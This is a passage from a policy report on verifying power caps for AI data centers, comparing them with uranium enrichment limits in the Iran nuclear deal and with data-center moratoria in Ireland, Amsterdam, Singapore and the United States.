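Within two years, an agreement that defined breakout as 1 GW would therefore give less warning than intended. The parties could instead set the amount in H100-equivalents and convert it to megawatts each year, using the best chips that anyone could have obtained. They would then need to know about one another's chips, as they would for a cap that falls as efficiency improves. Or they could choose a figure low enough to allow for several years of progress, such as 100 MW, but a party with a cryptocurrency mine to convert or an empty hall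 to fill could finish adding that much before anyone had agreed on a response.

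## Uranium enrichment limits as a precedent

The idea of breakout time comes from efforts to limit uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran capped the number of centrifuges enriching uranium and gave inspectors daily access to them. Centrifuges resemble data centers in that both have peaceful and dangerous uses, and both can do more with each new generation of equipment.

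### How enrichment works

Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235 (U-235), the form of the metal that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3% to 5% U-235, and bomb makers want about 90%.

An enrichment plant turns uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF₆), and feeds it into centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin faster than sound. The heavier gas gathers near the wall, so the gas near the center contains slightly more U-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so plants connect many into a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next. As Baker points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), an operator can rearrange centrifuges used for reactor fuel so that they produce weapons material.

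Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, T and F are the kilograms of enriched product, leftover uranium (called tails) and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of U-235 in each. V gives the value of a kilogram of uranium at a given U-235 concentration, and the SWU total is the value the plant adds. Because enrichment conserves both uranium and U-235, F = P × (p − t) ÷ (f − t) and T = F − P. An enrichment job takes a number of SWU, much as a training run takes a number of FLOP, and a plant's capacity in SWU per year corresponds to a computer's FLOP/s.

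### The breakout sum

A common yardstick for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium at 90%. If a plant starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% U-235 in the tails, it needs 5,456 kg of feed and ends up with 5,431 kg of tails:

SWU = 25 × 1.758 + 5,431 × 5.771 − 5,456 × 4.869 ≈ 4,800

The deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1. An IR-1 delivers a little under one SWU a year. At 0.9 SWU each, the 5,060 machines deliver about 4,550 a year, so enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes nearly 13 months. The limit was meant to cause a delay of about this length. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, says the limit ensured a breakout time of at least a year.

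The result changes greatly if the plant starts from uranium it has already enriched. In the table, natural uranium leaves tails at 0.3%, and every other starting material leaves tails at the concentration in the row above it.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work for 25 kg at 90% | Time on 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 5,460 kg | 4,820 SWU | 13 months |
| 3.67% | 750 kg | 1,310 SWU | 3.5 months |
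| 20% | 130 kg | 260 SWU | 3 weeks |
| 60% | 44 kg | 56 SWU | 4 to 5 days |

Real breakouts would take longer because the operator has to rearrange the cascades, but most of the work is still done at low enrichment levels. Enriching uranium to 3.67%, the level used in reactor fuel, already takes 73% of the work needed for a bomb, and enriching it to 20% takes about 95%.

This is why the deal also limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg of UF₆ at 3.67%, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. That stock would yield less than 7 kg of bomb material. Making the rest of the material for one bomb from natural uranium would bring the total work to about 3,900 SWU, or ten months of enrichment. Without the stock limit, Iran could have kept enough low-enriched uranium to make a bomb's worth in three and a half months with the same centrifuges.

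### What the 2015 deal limited

Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the agreement's technical limits, which took effect on January 16, 2016.

For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium only with the 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, in no more than 30 cascades at its Natanz plant. It had to put its other centrifuges into storage monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and could replace a broken IR-1 only with another IR-1. The annex also covered unused capacity. At Fordow, an underground plant where the deal banned enrichment for 15 years, Iran had to remove pipework, electrical cabling, control cabinets and vacuum pumps from the halls it emptied. A power cap that counted empty but fully wired data halls would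 follow the same reasoning.

The limits on enrichment level (3.67%) and stockpile (300 kg) ran for 15 years. Iran had to dilute any excess or sell it abroad. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, noted that uranium inside reactor fuel rods didn't count toward the stockpile limit, although Iran could in principle have extracted it. The annex partly closed this gap by exempting Iranian-made fuel only if the parties agreed that nobody could easily turn it back into UF₆.

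The deal allowed Iran to research better centrifuges, but in small steps. For ten years, Iran could test only named models, mostly one at a time or in small cascades, and couldn't accumulate enriched uranium from the tests. When it tested the IR-6 and IR-8, it had to remix the enriched and depleted gas. After eight and a half years, it could begin testing up to 30 machines of each of these two models. Iran could design new centrifuges on a computer, but it needed approval from the Joint Commission, a committee of the deal's parties, before building a prototype to test.

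Inspectors could visit Natanz every day. For 20 years they could track the rotor tubes and bellows that go into every centrifuge, and for 25 years they could follow uranium from the mine onward. If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, Iran had 14 days to agree on access. The Joint Commission then had seven days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by five of its eight votes, so Iran, Russia and China together couldn't block a visit. Iran had three more days to carry out the solution. The five-vote rule is a better model for a power cap than the consensus rule in the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, though the 24-day process would use up most of the month that a fast builder needs to fill a finished data hall with chips.

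Monitoring the Iran nuclear deal cost little. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost of verifying the deal's commitments and implementing Iran's broader inspection protocol at €10.4 million a year.

### What happened to the limits

Iran carried out the early steps, getting rid of 98% of its enriched uranium and removing more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, although the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) states that Iran was complying. A year later Iran began to drop its commitments one by one, and by February 2021 it had dropped the last. In June 2022 it had the IAEA's monitoring equipment removed. The agency lost track of centrifuge production and considers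 the gap in its records impossible to repair.

On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States later joined in. The IAEA's figures show how far Iran had moved from each limit by then:

| Limit in the deal | Due to last until | Situation just before the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges | January 2026 | over 20,000 centrifuges of four types |
| Enrichment to 3.67% | January 2031 | enrichment to 60% |
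| 300 kg of UF₆ (203 kg of uranium) | January 2031 | 9,875 kg of uranium, 441 kg of it at up to 60% |
| No enrichment at Fordow | January 2031 | Fordow enriching to 60% |
| Small tests of advanced models | January 2026 | full cascades of three advanced models |
| Monitoring of rotor production | January 2036 | none since February 2021 |

The total stock was almost 50 times the limit. Based on the table of breakout calculations, the 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60% would be enough for ten bombs, which matches the IAEA yardstick cited in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

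Since the attacks, nobody outside Iran has been able to check any of these numbers. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had access only to the Bushehr power station, and the agency could give no information on the size, makeup or location of the uranium stock, or on how many centrifuges Iran had. A June 2026 memorandum to end the war calls on Iran at minimum to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026).

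Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. IAEA inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing of Iran started. Seventeen months later, the IAEA was still trying to learn the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

A power cap would probably be easier to verify again after a gap in monitoring than an enrichment limit. Inspectors who returned to a declared data center after two years could determine its current capacity by reading its meters and inspecting its transformers. They wouldn't need the unbroken record that they need for uranium or for centrifuges in storage. But they couldn't find out what models the operator had trained in the meantime, or where it had moved any missing chips.

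### Centrifuge counts and megawatts

The newer IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges have roughly three to five times the output of an IR-1. If Iran had replaced all 5,060 IR-1s with them, the number of machines would have stayed the same, but a breakout from natural uranium would have taken two and a half to four months instead of 13. A cap in megawatts similarly allows more compute as chips become more efficient. If chips keep gaining about 1.4-fold a year in energy efficiency, the compute possible under a fixed cap would grow three- to fivefold in three to five years.

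Iran's negotiating partners anticipated this. The deal fixed the type of centrifuge as well as the number, slowed research on better ones, and changed the unit of measurement before they arrived in large numbers. EEAS's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution* (2016) sets out how the parties would measure the output of each type and use it to calculate installed capacity in years 11 to 13. Iran's plans for those years were part of the deal but were left out of the public text. The Associated Press obtained them, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) criticized the parties for keeping them secret.

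For AI, the equivalent of a limit in SWU is a limit in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents, and the equivalent of fixing the centrifuge type is a published list of permitted chips. Either would stop the allowed compute from growing as chips become more efficient, but only if inspectors checked the chips themselves. Fixing the type would be much harder for chips than for centrifuges. Iran built its own centrifuges in a few workshops for a single customer, while AI chips are sold commercially, so a freeze on new chip models would affect every buyer.

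A freeze on research also can't be restored once it lapses. The Arms Control Association argues that Iran's program and its routes to a bomb are now fundamentally different, so the terms of a good deal in 2015 wouldn't make a good deal in 2026. If a power cap lapsed for five years and the parties revived it at the same number of megawatts, it would allow more than five times as much compute as before.

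The other limits in the deal are harder to translate:

| Enrichment limit | What it held back | Nearest equivalent for AI | In a power cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of centrifuges | speed of enrichment | megawatts | yes |
| Type of centrifuge | output per machine | list of permitted chips | no |
| Enrichment level | closeness to bomb material | limit on the size of a training run | no |
| Stockpile | head start on a bomb | limit on partly trained models | no |
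| Rotor production | secret machines | tracking of chip production | no |
| Enrichment only at Natanz | secret plants | register of data centers | partly |

The enrichment-level limit worked because inspectors could measure the product. The annex allowed instruments that read the enrichment level of the flowing gas and electronic seals that transmitted their own status. Electricity has no comparable property that shows whether it powers training or inference, so a power cap can't separate the two. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would fill this gap with "chip-use verification," which relies on checks of the chips' work that are still in development.

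A power cap has no equivalent of the limit on uranium stockpiles because nobody stores useful amounts of electricity. But developers can stockpile partly trained models, which are the closest thing in AI to low-enriched uranium because they contain work that nobody has to repeat. Reactor fuel contains 73% of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium. At a 100 MW site with H100s, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 500 days in 16-bit arithmetic. If the developer had legally completed 73% of that training beforehand, the rest would take 135 days. Enforcing a limit on partly trained models would be much harder than weighing uranium, because anyone with access to a model can copy it. The head start isn't always usable, because some training starts over when the design changes.

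A power cap would resemble the Iran deal with only its first limit, and without that limit's rule on machine types.

### Soviet enrichment and the Urals power grid

American analysts once estimated uranium enrichment from electricity use, and inspectors would have a similar task under a power cap. Early enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which takes huge amounts of power to pump UF₆ repeatedly through porous barriers. A plant's output was proportional to the electricity it used.

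In *The Decryption of a Picture*, an article written for the CIA, Lowenhaupt describes how his colleague Charles Reeves worked out the power supply to Soviet nuclear plants. Reeves had once run the power control room at Boston Edison. In August 1958 he came across a photograph of the Urals grid's control room in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. A board on the wall showed power stations, substations and the lines between them, but censors had taped over the names and meters.

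Reeves recognized a hydroelectric station near Perm from the way its transmission lines connected, which he had seen in a Soviet trade journal, and used it as a starting point. A British delegation had counted five generators at one power station and eight at another, and he found boards with five and eight symbols in the right places. He compared the lengths of power lines reported in the Soviet press with distances on a map, and traced the lines' routes through the forest in photographs from reconnaissance balloons. He recalled using 103 newspaper and journal references, four delegation reports, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs.

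In April 1959, Reeves estimated that the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk was supplied with 1,000 MW of power, plus or minus 15%. Photographs taken by an American U-2 spy plane that July showed that his estimate was only about 10% too high. Today's public estimates of data-center power from satellite images are less accurate. But Reeves took eight months to cover just three sites, and he relied heavily on information from the Soviet press.

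Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, reports that by 1965 American intelligence had reasonably accurate estimates of the power going into Soviet diffusion plants, but very uncertain ones of the plants' efficiency and therefore of how much enriched uranium they produced. An inspector who knows a data center's power but not its chips would be similarly uncertain about its computing capacity.

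Gaseous diffusion takes roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU, while modern centrifuges take about 50, so modern centrifuges could do the work of a 1,000 MW diffusion plant on about 21 MW. The Soviet Union started a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 at Novouralsk, the closed city that the CIA knew as Verkh Neyvinsk. Reeves was estimating the power supply to the same site, where centrifuges were making electricity use a poor guide to enrichment. A full industrial centrifuge plant was running there by 1964. That year, an American intelligence estimate judged significant centrifuge production unlikely, citing the size of the diffusion complex.

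When an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge program went home and patented the design, Soviet officials chose not to object, so that the West would go on believing they relied on diffusion. To help hide the first Soviet plutonium complex, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, urged in 1945 that it move to a lakeside site, where lake water would remove the need for cooling towers, which give off steam. A government trying to hide a data center from satellites could also cool it with lake water.

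In Iran's case, electricity use reveals almost nothing about enrichment. At 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, enriching enough uranium for one bomb over a year takes less than 30 kW on average. The IR-1 centrifuge is less efficient than modern machines, but even at ten times that consumption, the plant would use under 300 kW, about as much as a supermarket. Before the deal, JINSA, an American security advocacy group, warned that research on more efficient centrifuges would make secret enrichment easier.

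Efficiency gains should weaken power as a limit on AI more slowly and less completely than they did for uranium enrichment. If chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year, they would take more than a decade to match the 48-fold gain from replacing diffusion with centrifuges. The Soviet Union needed a certain amount of enriched uranium and could make it with less power, whereas AI companies use each gain in efficiency to compute more. Scher and Thiergart also expect the largest data centers to keep needing a lot of power, but they think a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in separate clusters of 5,000.

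### A reactor limit in megawatts

The Iran deal also contains a limit that is literally in megawatts. The redesigned research reactor at Arak could have a thermal power, meaning the rate at which its core gives off heat, of no more than 20 MW. The limit was there because reactors produce plutonium, the other bomb material, as they run:

plutonium = thermal power × days of operation × plutonium per megawatt-day

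The original design was for a reactor of about 40 MW fueled with natural uranium. Reactors of that kind make roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, so 250 days at full power would have produced about 9 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for one bomb. Halving the power, with no other changes, would have cut production to about 4.5 kg.

The deal halved the reactor's power and changed its fuel to uranium enriched to 3.67%, which makes much less plutonium for the same heat. According to the annex's preliminary figures, the fuel would contain about 850 grams of plutonium-239 at the end of a 250-day cycle. That is about 78% of the total plutonium, so the total would be around 1.1 kg. Weapon designers prefer plutonium with over 90% plutonium-239. The lower power reduced the plutonium by a factor of two, and the new fuel reduced it by another factor of four. Iran also had to send the spent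 fuel abroad, normally within a year of unloading, so it couldn't accumulate plutonium from several cycles.

The restrictions on Iran's Arak reactor are the closest precedent for a power cap. They limited the reactor's power, fixed the amount of plutonium produced per megawatt-day (the counterpart of compute per megawatt), and removed the stockpile.

The 20 MW figure also raised a familiar problem of definition. The conceptual design gives the main piping a maximum coolant flow of 610 kg per second. With the planned temperature rise of 31 degrees, that flow could remove almost 80 MW of heat, so the piping wouldn't have limited the reactor to 20 MW. The limit depended on the fuel, the approved design and IAEA monitoring. The agency could at least check power directly by calculating heat output from the coolant's flow rate and temperature rise, much as an inspector could read a data center's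 electricity use from a meter.

Nobody tested the limit on a running reactor. According to the IAEA, the reactor was still under construction and contained no nuclear material when it was hit in the June 2025 attacks.

### What writers on AI treaties conclude

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the most direct comparison, likening AI training to uranium enrichment because each depends on an input (chips and uranium, respectively) that is hard to produce and might be possible to regulate. Electricity doesn't fit this comparison because every country produces it and uses it for many purposes. The paper does treat large data centers as detectable, giving Amazon's 960 MW campus beside a nuclear power station as an example.

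Baker's study of what nuclear inspection achieved, the most careful available, covers three groups of agreements, on the spread of nuclear weapons, on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used inspection system has had no known major failure, but weaker earlier systems did fail. Early IAEA inspections concentrated on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection. Governments then gave inspectors much broader access, including the right to visit nearly any location in countries that accept the Additional Protocol. A power cap that relied only on meters at declared data centers would repeat the early mistake of overlooking undeclared sites.

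Arms inspectors have used a method much like metering a data center's power at the site boundary. The United States and the Soviet Union stationed monitors on each other's territory at three missile assembly plants. Thirty of them lived near a plant and, without going inside, checked everything leaving through the gates that was large enough to hold a banned missile. This worked because a missile has a known size. A boundary meter would protect secrets just as well, but inspectors couldn't identify a forbidden activity with it in the same way.

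Baker also explains that false declarations are still useful. One inspection can expose the lie if a country has to report each site separately, whereas other countries need to know about many of its sites to disprove a national total. A national power cap should therefore come with a list of sites and their megawatts.

Baker's conclusions for AI concern checks built into chips, not electricity. He argues that the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those governments managed in the nuclear case, provided that researchers first develop inspection methods that protect companies' secrets. He also recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it when the political will exists, as the IAEA did when it moved from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities. The European reporting rule for data centers could be such a start. He cautions that states are probably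 less willing to accept burdensome checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they see AI as less dangerous.

Others doubt that the nuclear experience carries over. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable method can detect a harmful AI system in advance. A power cap partly avoids this objection because engineers can measure megawatts, but power capacity is only loosely connected to harm, whereas uranium enriched to 90% is dangerous in itself. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation.

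The Iran case also suggests that no unit of measurement can remove the risk of a country leaving an agreement. The technical side was working in Iran, and inspectors were still counting centrifuges and weighing uranium when the United States left the deal. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their study of AI agreements to technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes.

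## Grid pauses in Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore

Ireland, two Dutch municipalities and Singapore all restricted new data centers between 2019 and 2021. Enough time has passed to see whether the limits held, how electricity use changed afterward, and where some of the developers went.

These pauses can't show how a power cap on AI would work. The authorities were worried about grids, land and emissions, and their statistics don't separate AI from other computing. Companies had little reason to build in secret, since one that couldn't build in Dublin could build openly elsewhere. The authorities also acted because demand was booming, so growth after a pause doesn't by itself prove that the pause failed.

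Grid companies rate connections in megavolt-amperes (MVA). For a data center, the figure is close to the same number of megawatts.

| Place | Who acted, and when | What they limited | What they let through | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | energy regulator, from November 2021 | new grid contracts | all existing contracts | new connection rules, December 2025 |
| Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer | municipalities, July 2019, for a year | new projects, through zoning | projects under way | allowances in MVA up to 2030 |
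| Singapore | national government, 2019 to 2022 | new data-center capacity | sites already authorized | 80 MW awarded in 2023, then a call for 200 MW |

### Ireland: load growth on old contracts

Ireland's Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) issued its direction on data-center connections on November 23, 2021, on advice from EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid. According to a parliamentary record, Oireachtas (2024), the direction set criteria for judging each data center's application, including whether the site was in a constrained part of the network and whether the applicant could bring its own generation or storage to match its demand. William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* notes that the CRU thought a moratorium inappropriate, but argues that the criteria amounted to one.

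The *All-Island Resource Adequacy Assessment 2026–2035*, by EirGrid and Northern Ireland's grid operator, SONI, supports the law firm's account. It reports that only one new data center had met the criteria and signed a contract by June 30, 2025, more than three and a half years after the criteria were introduced.

So the limit on contracts held, but electricity use kept rising. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) publishes metered consumption every year:

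| Year | Data centers | Change on year before | Average power | All other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,490 GWh | +14% | 284 MW | 24,015 GWh |
| 2020 | 3,030 GWh | +22% | 345 MW | 24,025 GWh |
| 2021 | 4,012 GWh | +32% | 458 MW | 24,493 GWh |
| 2022 | 5,273 GWh | +31% | 602 MW | 24,551 GWh |
| 2023 | 6,339 GWh | +20% | 724 MW | 24,242 GWh |
| 2024 | 6,973 GWh | +10% | 794 MW | 24,930 GWh |
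| 2025 | 7,663 GWh | +10% | 875 MW | 25,324 GWh |

Yearly electricity use by data centers in Ireland rose by 3,651 GWh in the four years after the direction, compared with 2,250 GWh in the four years before it. Their share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% to 23%.

Nearly all of this growth must have come from older contracts, since the grid companies signed almost no new ones. EirGrid and SONI put the contracted capacity of data centers and other new technology loads at about 2,400 MVA. Customers used 959 MVA of that in 2024, or 40%, which is at the bottom of the range that Rosenberg and colleagues found for long-connected sites in Texas. The median forecast for 2035, which includes only customers who already have a contract, is 1,870 MVA. In 2035, fourteen years after the direction, the load would still be growing toward a total that Irish grid companies had mostly agreed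 to by 2021.

It is less clear whether the direction slowed growth at all. If data centers' electricity use had kept growing at the 23% annual average of the four years to 2021, it would have reached about 9,100 GWh in 2025, 19% more than they actually used.

The direction probably explains little of that gap, because a site that failed to get a contract in 2022 would have drawn little power by 2025 even with one. Percentage growth also tends to slow as the total grows. High electricity prices may also have contributed, but they peaked in 2022, when data-center use still grew 31%. The direction's main effect will probably come in the years when the refused sites would have been filling up.

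Nobody publishes the computing capacity behind these figures. Metered power rose 1.9-fold from 2021 to 2025. If these had been AI data centers whose operators always installed the newest chips, and efficiency had improved 1.4-fold a year, compute would have grown about sevenfold. The real increase was surely smaller, since much of the Irish load is presumably ordinary cloud computing.

The Irish case is a strong reason for a power cap to count contracted capacity from the start. The freeze on new contracts in effect capped load at about 2,400 MVA, two and a half times what customers were using in 2024. To hold the load near its 2021 level, the government would have had to cancel or buy back contracts that companies had already signed and were building on.

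Data-center electricity use is also hard to count, even in Ireland, which has no reason to hide it. The electricity data don't label data centers, so CSO statisticians find them by searching for operators' names, reading industry reports and checking which business each very large customer is in. When the energy regulator (CRU) announced its new policy, it cited an EirGrid projection of 9.4 TWh for 2025, but the statisticians counted 7.7 TWh. Some of the gap may come from forecasting error and some from differences in which customers are counted as data centers.

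### Gas in place of the grid

Developers who couldn't get grid power turned to the gas network. In July 2022, about eight months after the direction, the government published a statement on data centers that opposed "islanded" sites, which have no grid connection and run mainly on their own fossil-fuel generators. Gas Networks Ireland, the state-owned pipeline company, then stopped signing contracts with data centers beyond the 11 it already had, according to The Irish Times' *15 data centres awaiting decision on gas network connection* (2025).

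Those 11 contracts allow a maximum load of 2,100 MW. A November 2023 parliamentary answer (Oireachtas, 2023) lists 19 more enquiries totaling 8,100 MW. In June 2025, 15 data centers were still waiting, some for up to three years. Connecting them would have taken the total to around 7,400 MW.

These megawatts measure gas input. At 40% to 50% efficiency, the 5,300 MW in the 2025 queue could generate 2,100 to 2,700 MW of electricity, about as much as the grid companies had contracted to all Irish data centers. That figure overstates how much load was meant to get around the grid restrictions, because the pipeline company expected most of the applicants to have grid connections too. Peter Lantry of the data-center company Equinix also told The Irish Times that gas is often for backup. Equinix had a gas contract that it couldn't use because its application for a grid connection had been terminated.

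According to the 2023 answer, the gas pipeline company held no information on its customers' electricity connections, so it couldn't tell the government how many of the data centers on its network had no grid connection. To enforce a cap that covers on-site generation, someone would have to match the gas company's customer list with the grid company's.

### Ireland's new connection rules

The CRU replaced the 2021 direction with a new policy on December 12, 2025, but applications already in progress stay under the old criteria. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) applies the policy to data centers of 1 MVA or more on the transmission grid. An applicant must provide new generation or storage, on site or nearby, that covers its full contracted capacity after an allowance for downtime. Within six years of switching on, it must also meet 80% of its yearly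 demand from new renewable projects in Ireland.

Some of these rules would suit a power cap. Developers may not split a large project to qualify for the lighter terms that apply below 10 MVA, and a larger site can't increase its load until the matching generation is running. But if the cap counted on-site generation as well as the grid contract, a 100 MW data center with 100 MW of generators would count as 200 MW, even though the generators sell into the wholesale market through their own connection and meter. The cap could exclude separately connected generators if inspectors checked that no cable ran from them to the data halls.

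The new policy may change very little in Dublin, because applicants must bring generators that the network there can't take. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) calls the greater Dublin region "fully constrained". The current that would surge through its network in a fault is already a serious problem, and every new generator adds to it. EirGrid thinks the Galway, Limerick and Cork areas could take 150 to 300 MW between them, but it considers connections there unlikely before the mid-2030s.

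The policy's future was uncertain when EirGrid published the rules in May 2026 because it faced a court challenge. The policy may also move demand back toward gas, a possibility the CRU acknowledges, according to Philip Lee's *CRU Proposed Direction on Interruptible Gas Connections* (2026).

### Amsterdam: from a zoning freeze to an allowance

The Dutch municipalities had no control over the grid. Zoning already allowed data centers on many sites, and the grid companies Liander and TenneT were legally obliged to connect them, as the Dutch technology magazine Computable explained at the time. The municipalities therefore used planning law to pause new projects. The Municipality of Haarlemmermeer's *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019) records that the council voted on July 11, 2019 to put data centers "on hold" throughout the municipality for one year while it wrote a policy, and that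 Amsterdam was doing the same. Projects already under way could continue, according to the Dutch Data Center Association's *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* (2019).

The limits set after the Amsterdam pause are the closest of the three cases to a power cap. Amsterdam set aside 670 MVA for data centers until 2030, or 67 MVA a year, in four named areas. Haarlemmermeer also named four areas and made 750 MVA available, according to the Dutch Data Center Association's later article, *The future of data centers in the Amsterdam Metropolitan Area*. The law firm Stibbe gives 550 MVA for Haarlemmermeer in *Increasing control of data centre locations*. One of the figures may include capacity the municipality had already promised.

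A municipal notice in the official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen (2020), forecast demand of 2,500 MVA in the whole Amsterdam region by 2030. The two municipalities together allowed about half of that.

According to SDIA's *Policy Haarlemmermeer 2020*, Haarlemmermeer's rule has no minimum size, while those of Amsterdam and the province of North Holland start at 5 MVA. A site just under 5 MVA could hold roughly 5,000 H100-equivalents if it had as much compute per unit of power as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, so a rule meant to limit AI would need to have no minimum size, like Haarlemmermeer's.

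The province then adopted its own strategy in January 2022. An interim national decision stopped municipalities from granting building permits for "hyperscale" data centers, the largest kind (DLA Piper, 2022). The permanent national rule again spares existing sites and those that already had permission, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Challenges in the Dutch Data Center Market*.

The national definition covers only sites of more than 10 hectares with a connection of at least 70 MW. Requiring both made sense when planners assumed about 10 MVA per hectare, as the municipal notice did, but AI halls are far denser. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s fit into 2,000 square meters, so 100,000 would need about two hectares of floor. Even with room for cooling and a substation, a developer might keep such a site under 10 hectares and outside the rule, although it would draw well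 over 70 MW. A limit on AI power should therefore not depend on area.

### Singapore: megawatts by competition

Singapore's government told the industry in 2019 that it was imposing a "temporary pause" on data-center growth, citing the land, water and energy data centers use, according to the country's Economic Development Board (EDB). DatacenterDynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk, and GDS for 80MW data center trial* reports that developers could still build facilities the government had already authorized.

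A minister announced in March 2022 that Singapore's pause would end, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022), and in July the government invited bids for a limited amount of new capacity. It received more than 20 bids, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in data centre pilot programme*. A year later it awarded about 80 MW to four bidders, roughly the IT power of one building at Google's Omaha campus. A second call, for at least 200 MW, ran through March 2026, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres*.

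Singapore's regime is the strictest of the three and the only one in which the government picks the projects. It shows that a state can ration data-center power in megawatts, at least when it controls a small territory and can make companies compete for approval. An international version would have to specify whether its megawatt limits apply to IT power or facility power.

Rationing didn't steer capacity away from AI, though. When EDB (2023) announced the 80 MW, it promised to release more in the near term to support "emerging needs" for AI computing. A government that allocates scarce power by economic value will probably give a large share to AI, so a cap on all data-center power could raise AI's share even faster than the market would.

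### Where the projects went

The best-known case of spillover is Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* lists scarce land, strict planning controls and environmental rules as the reasons global technology companies looked there. It also ranks Singapore as the second most expensive place in the world to build a data center in 2025, at $14.53 per watt. Some of these companies would have chosen Johor even without the pause, because land and construction are cheaper there. A single large AI campus would also have needed several times the capacity that Singapore later offered.

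Amsterdam seems to have lost ground more slowly. Almost five years after the freeze, DatacenterDynamics' *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium* still ranked it third in Europe but predicted that Paris would soon overtake it. The ranking depends as much on Paris's growth as on Amsterdam's restrictions, so it is weak evidence that projects moved from Amsterdam to Paris.

Lantry said in 2025 that Ireland was "no longer on the radar" for investors, though Equinix had an interest in looser rules. A survey for the regulator that year found the opposite. The Irish Times' *New data centres may need additional electricity supply* (2025) reports that data centers might need 5.8 GW beyond what they had already contracted in the medium term, nearly as much as Ireland's peak demand of about 6 GW. But answering the survey didn't commit developers to building anything, and they may have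 expressed interest in several countries at once, as developers in Texas file several requests for one project.

AI compute would probably move across borders more than these cases suggest. According to the Amsterdam notice, many data centers were within about 10 km of the city's internet exchanges, and these could not locate elsewhere. Banks and cloud companies pay to be that close because their customers need fast connections. A training run has no customers waiting on it, so its owner can put it wherever there is power. A cap that covered Singapore but not Johor would do little except move training runs across the border.

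## The American data-center moratoria of 2026

In 2026, hundreds of American towns and counties, and then three states, paused some of the approvals that new data centers need. Most of the officials behind these pauses wanted to protect electricity bills, water supplies and quiet neighborhoods. The main exception is a US Senate bill based on the dangers of AI itself, and it has little chance of becoming law.

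### From county boards to governors

A local moratorium is normally a vote by a city council or county board to stop approving data centers for a set period, often while staff write new rules. It works through zoning and local building permits, so it applies only to land that the council or board controls. Projects already approved can usually go ahead. The number of local moratoria passed rose from 8 in June 2025 to 173 in June 2026, according to an October Axios report. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, published the same month, put the total above 300.

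State legislatures had less success. Several bills for statewide halts failed, and Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed one that had passed. In June, New York's legislature passed a one-year halt on state permits for sites with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. The bill also included labor protections and new rates for data centers' electricity and water, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it when she issued her own order on July 14, which set the threshold at 50 MW.

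### What New York stopped

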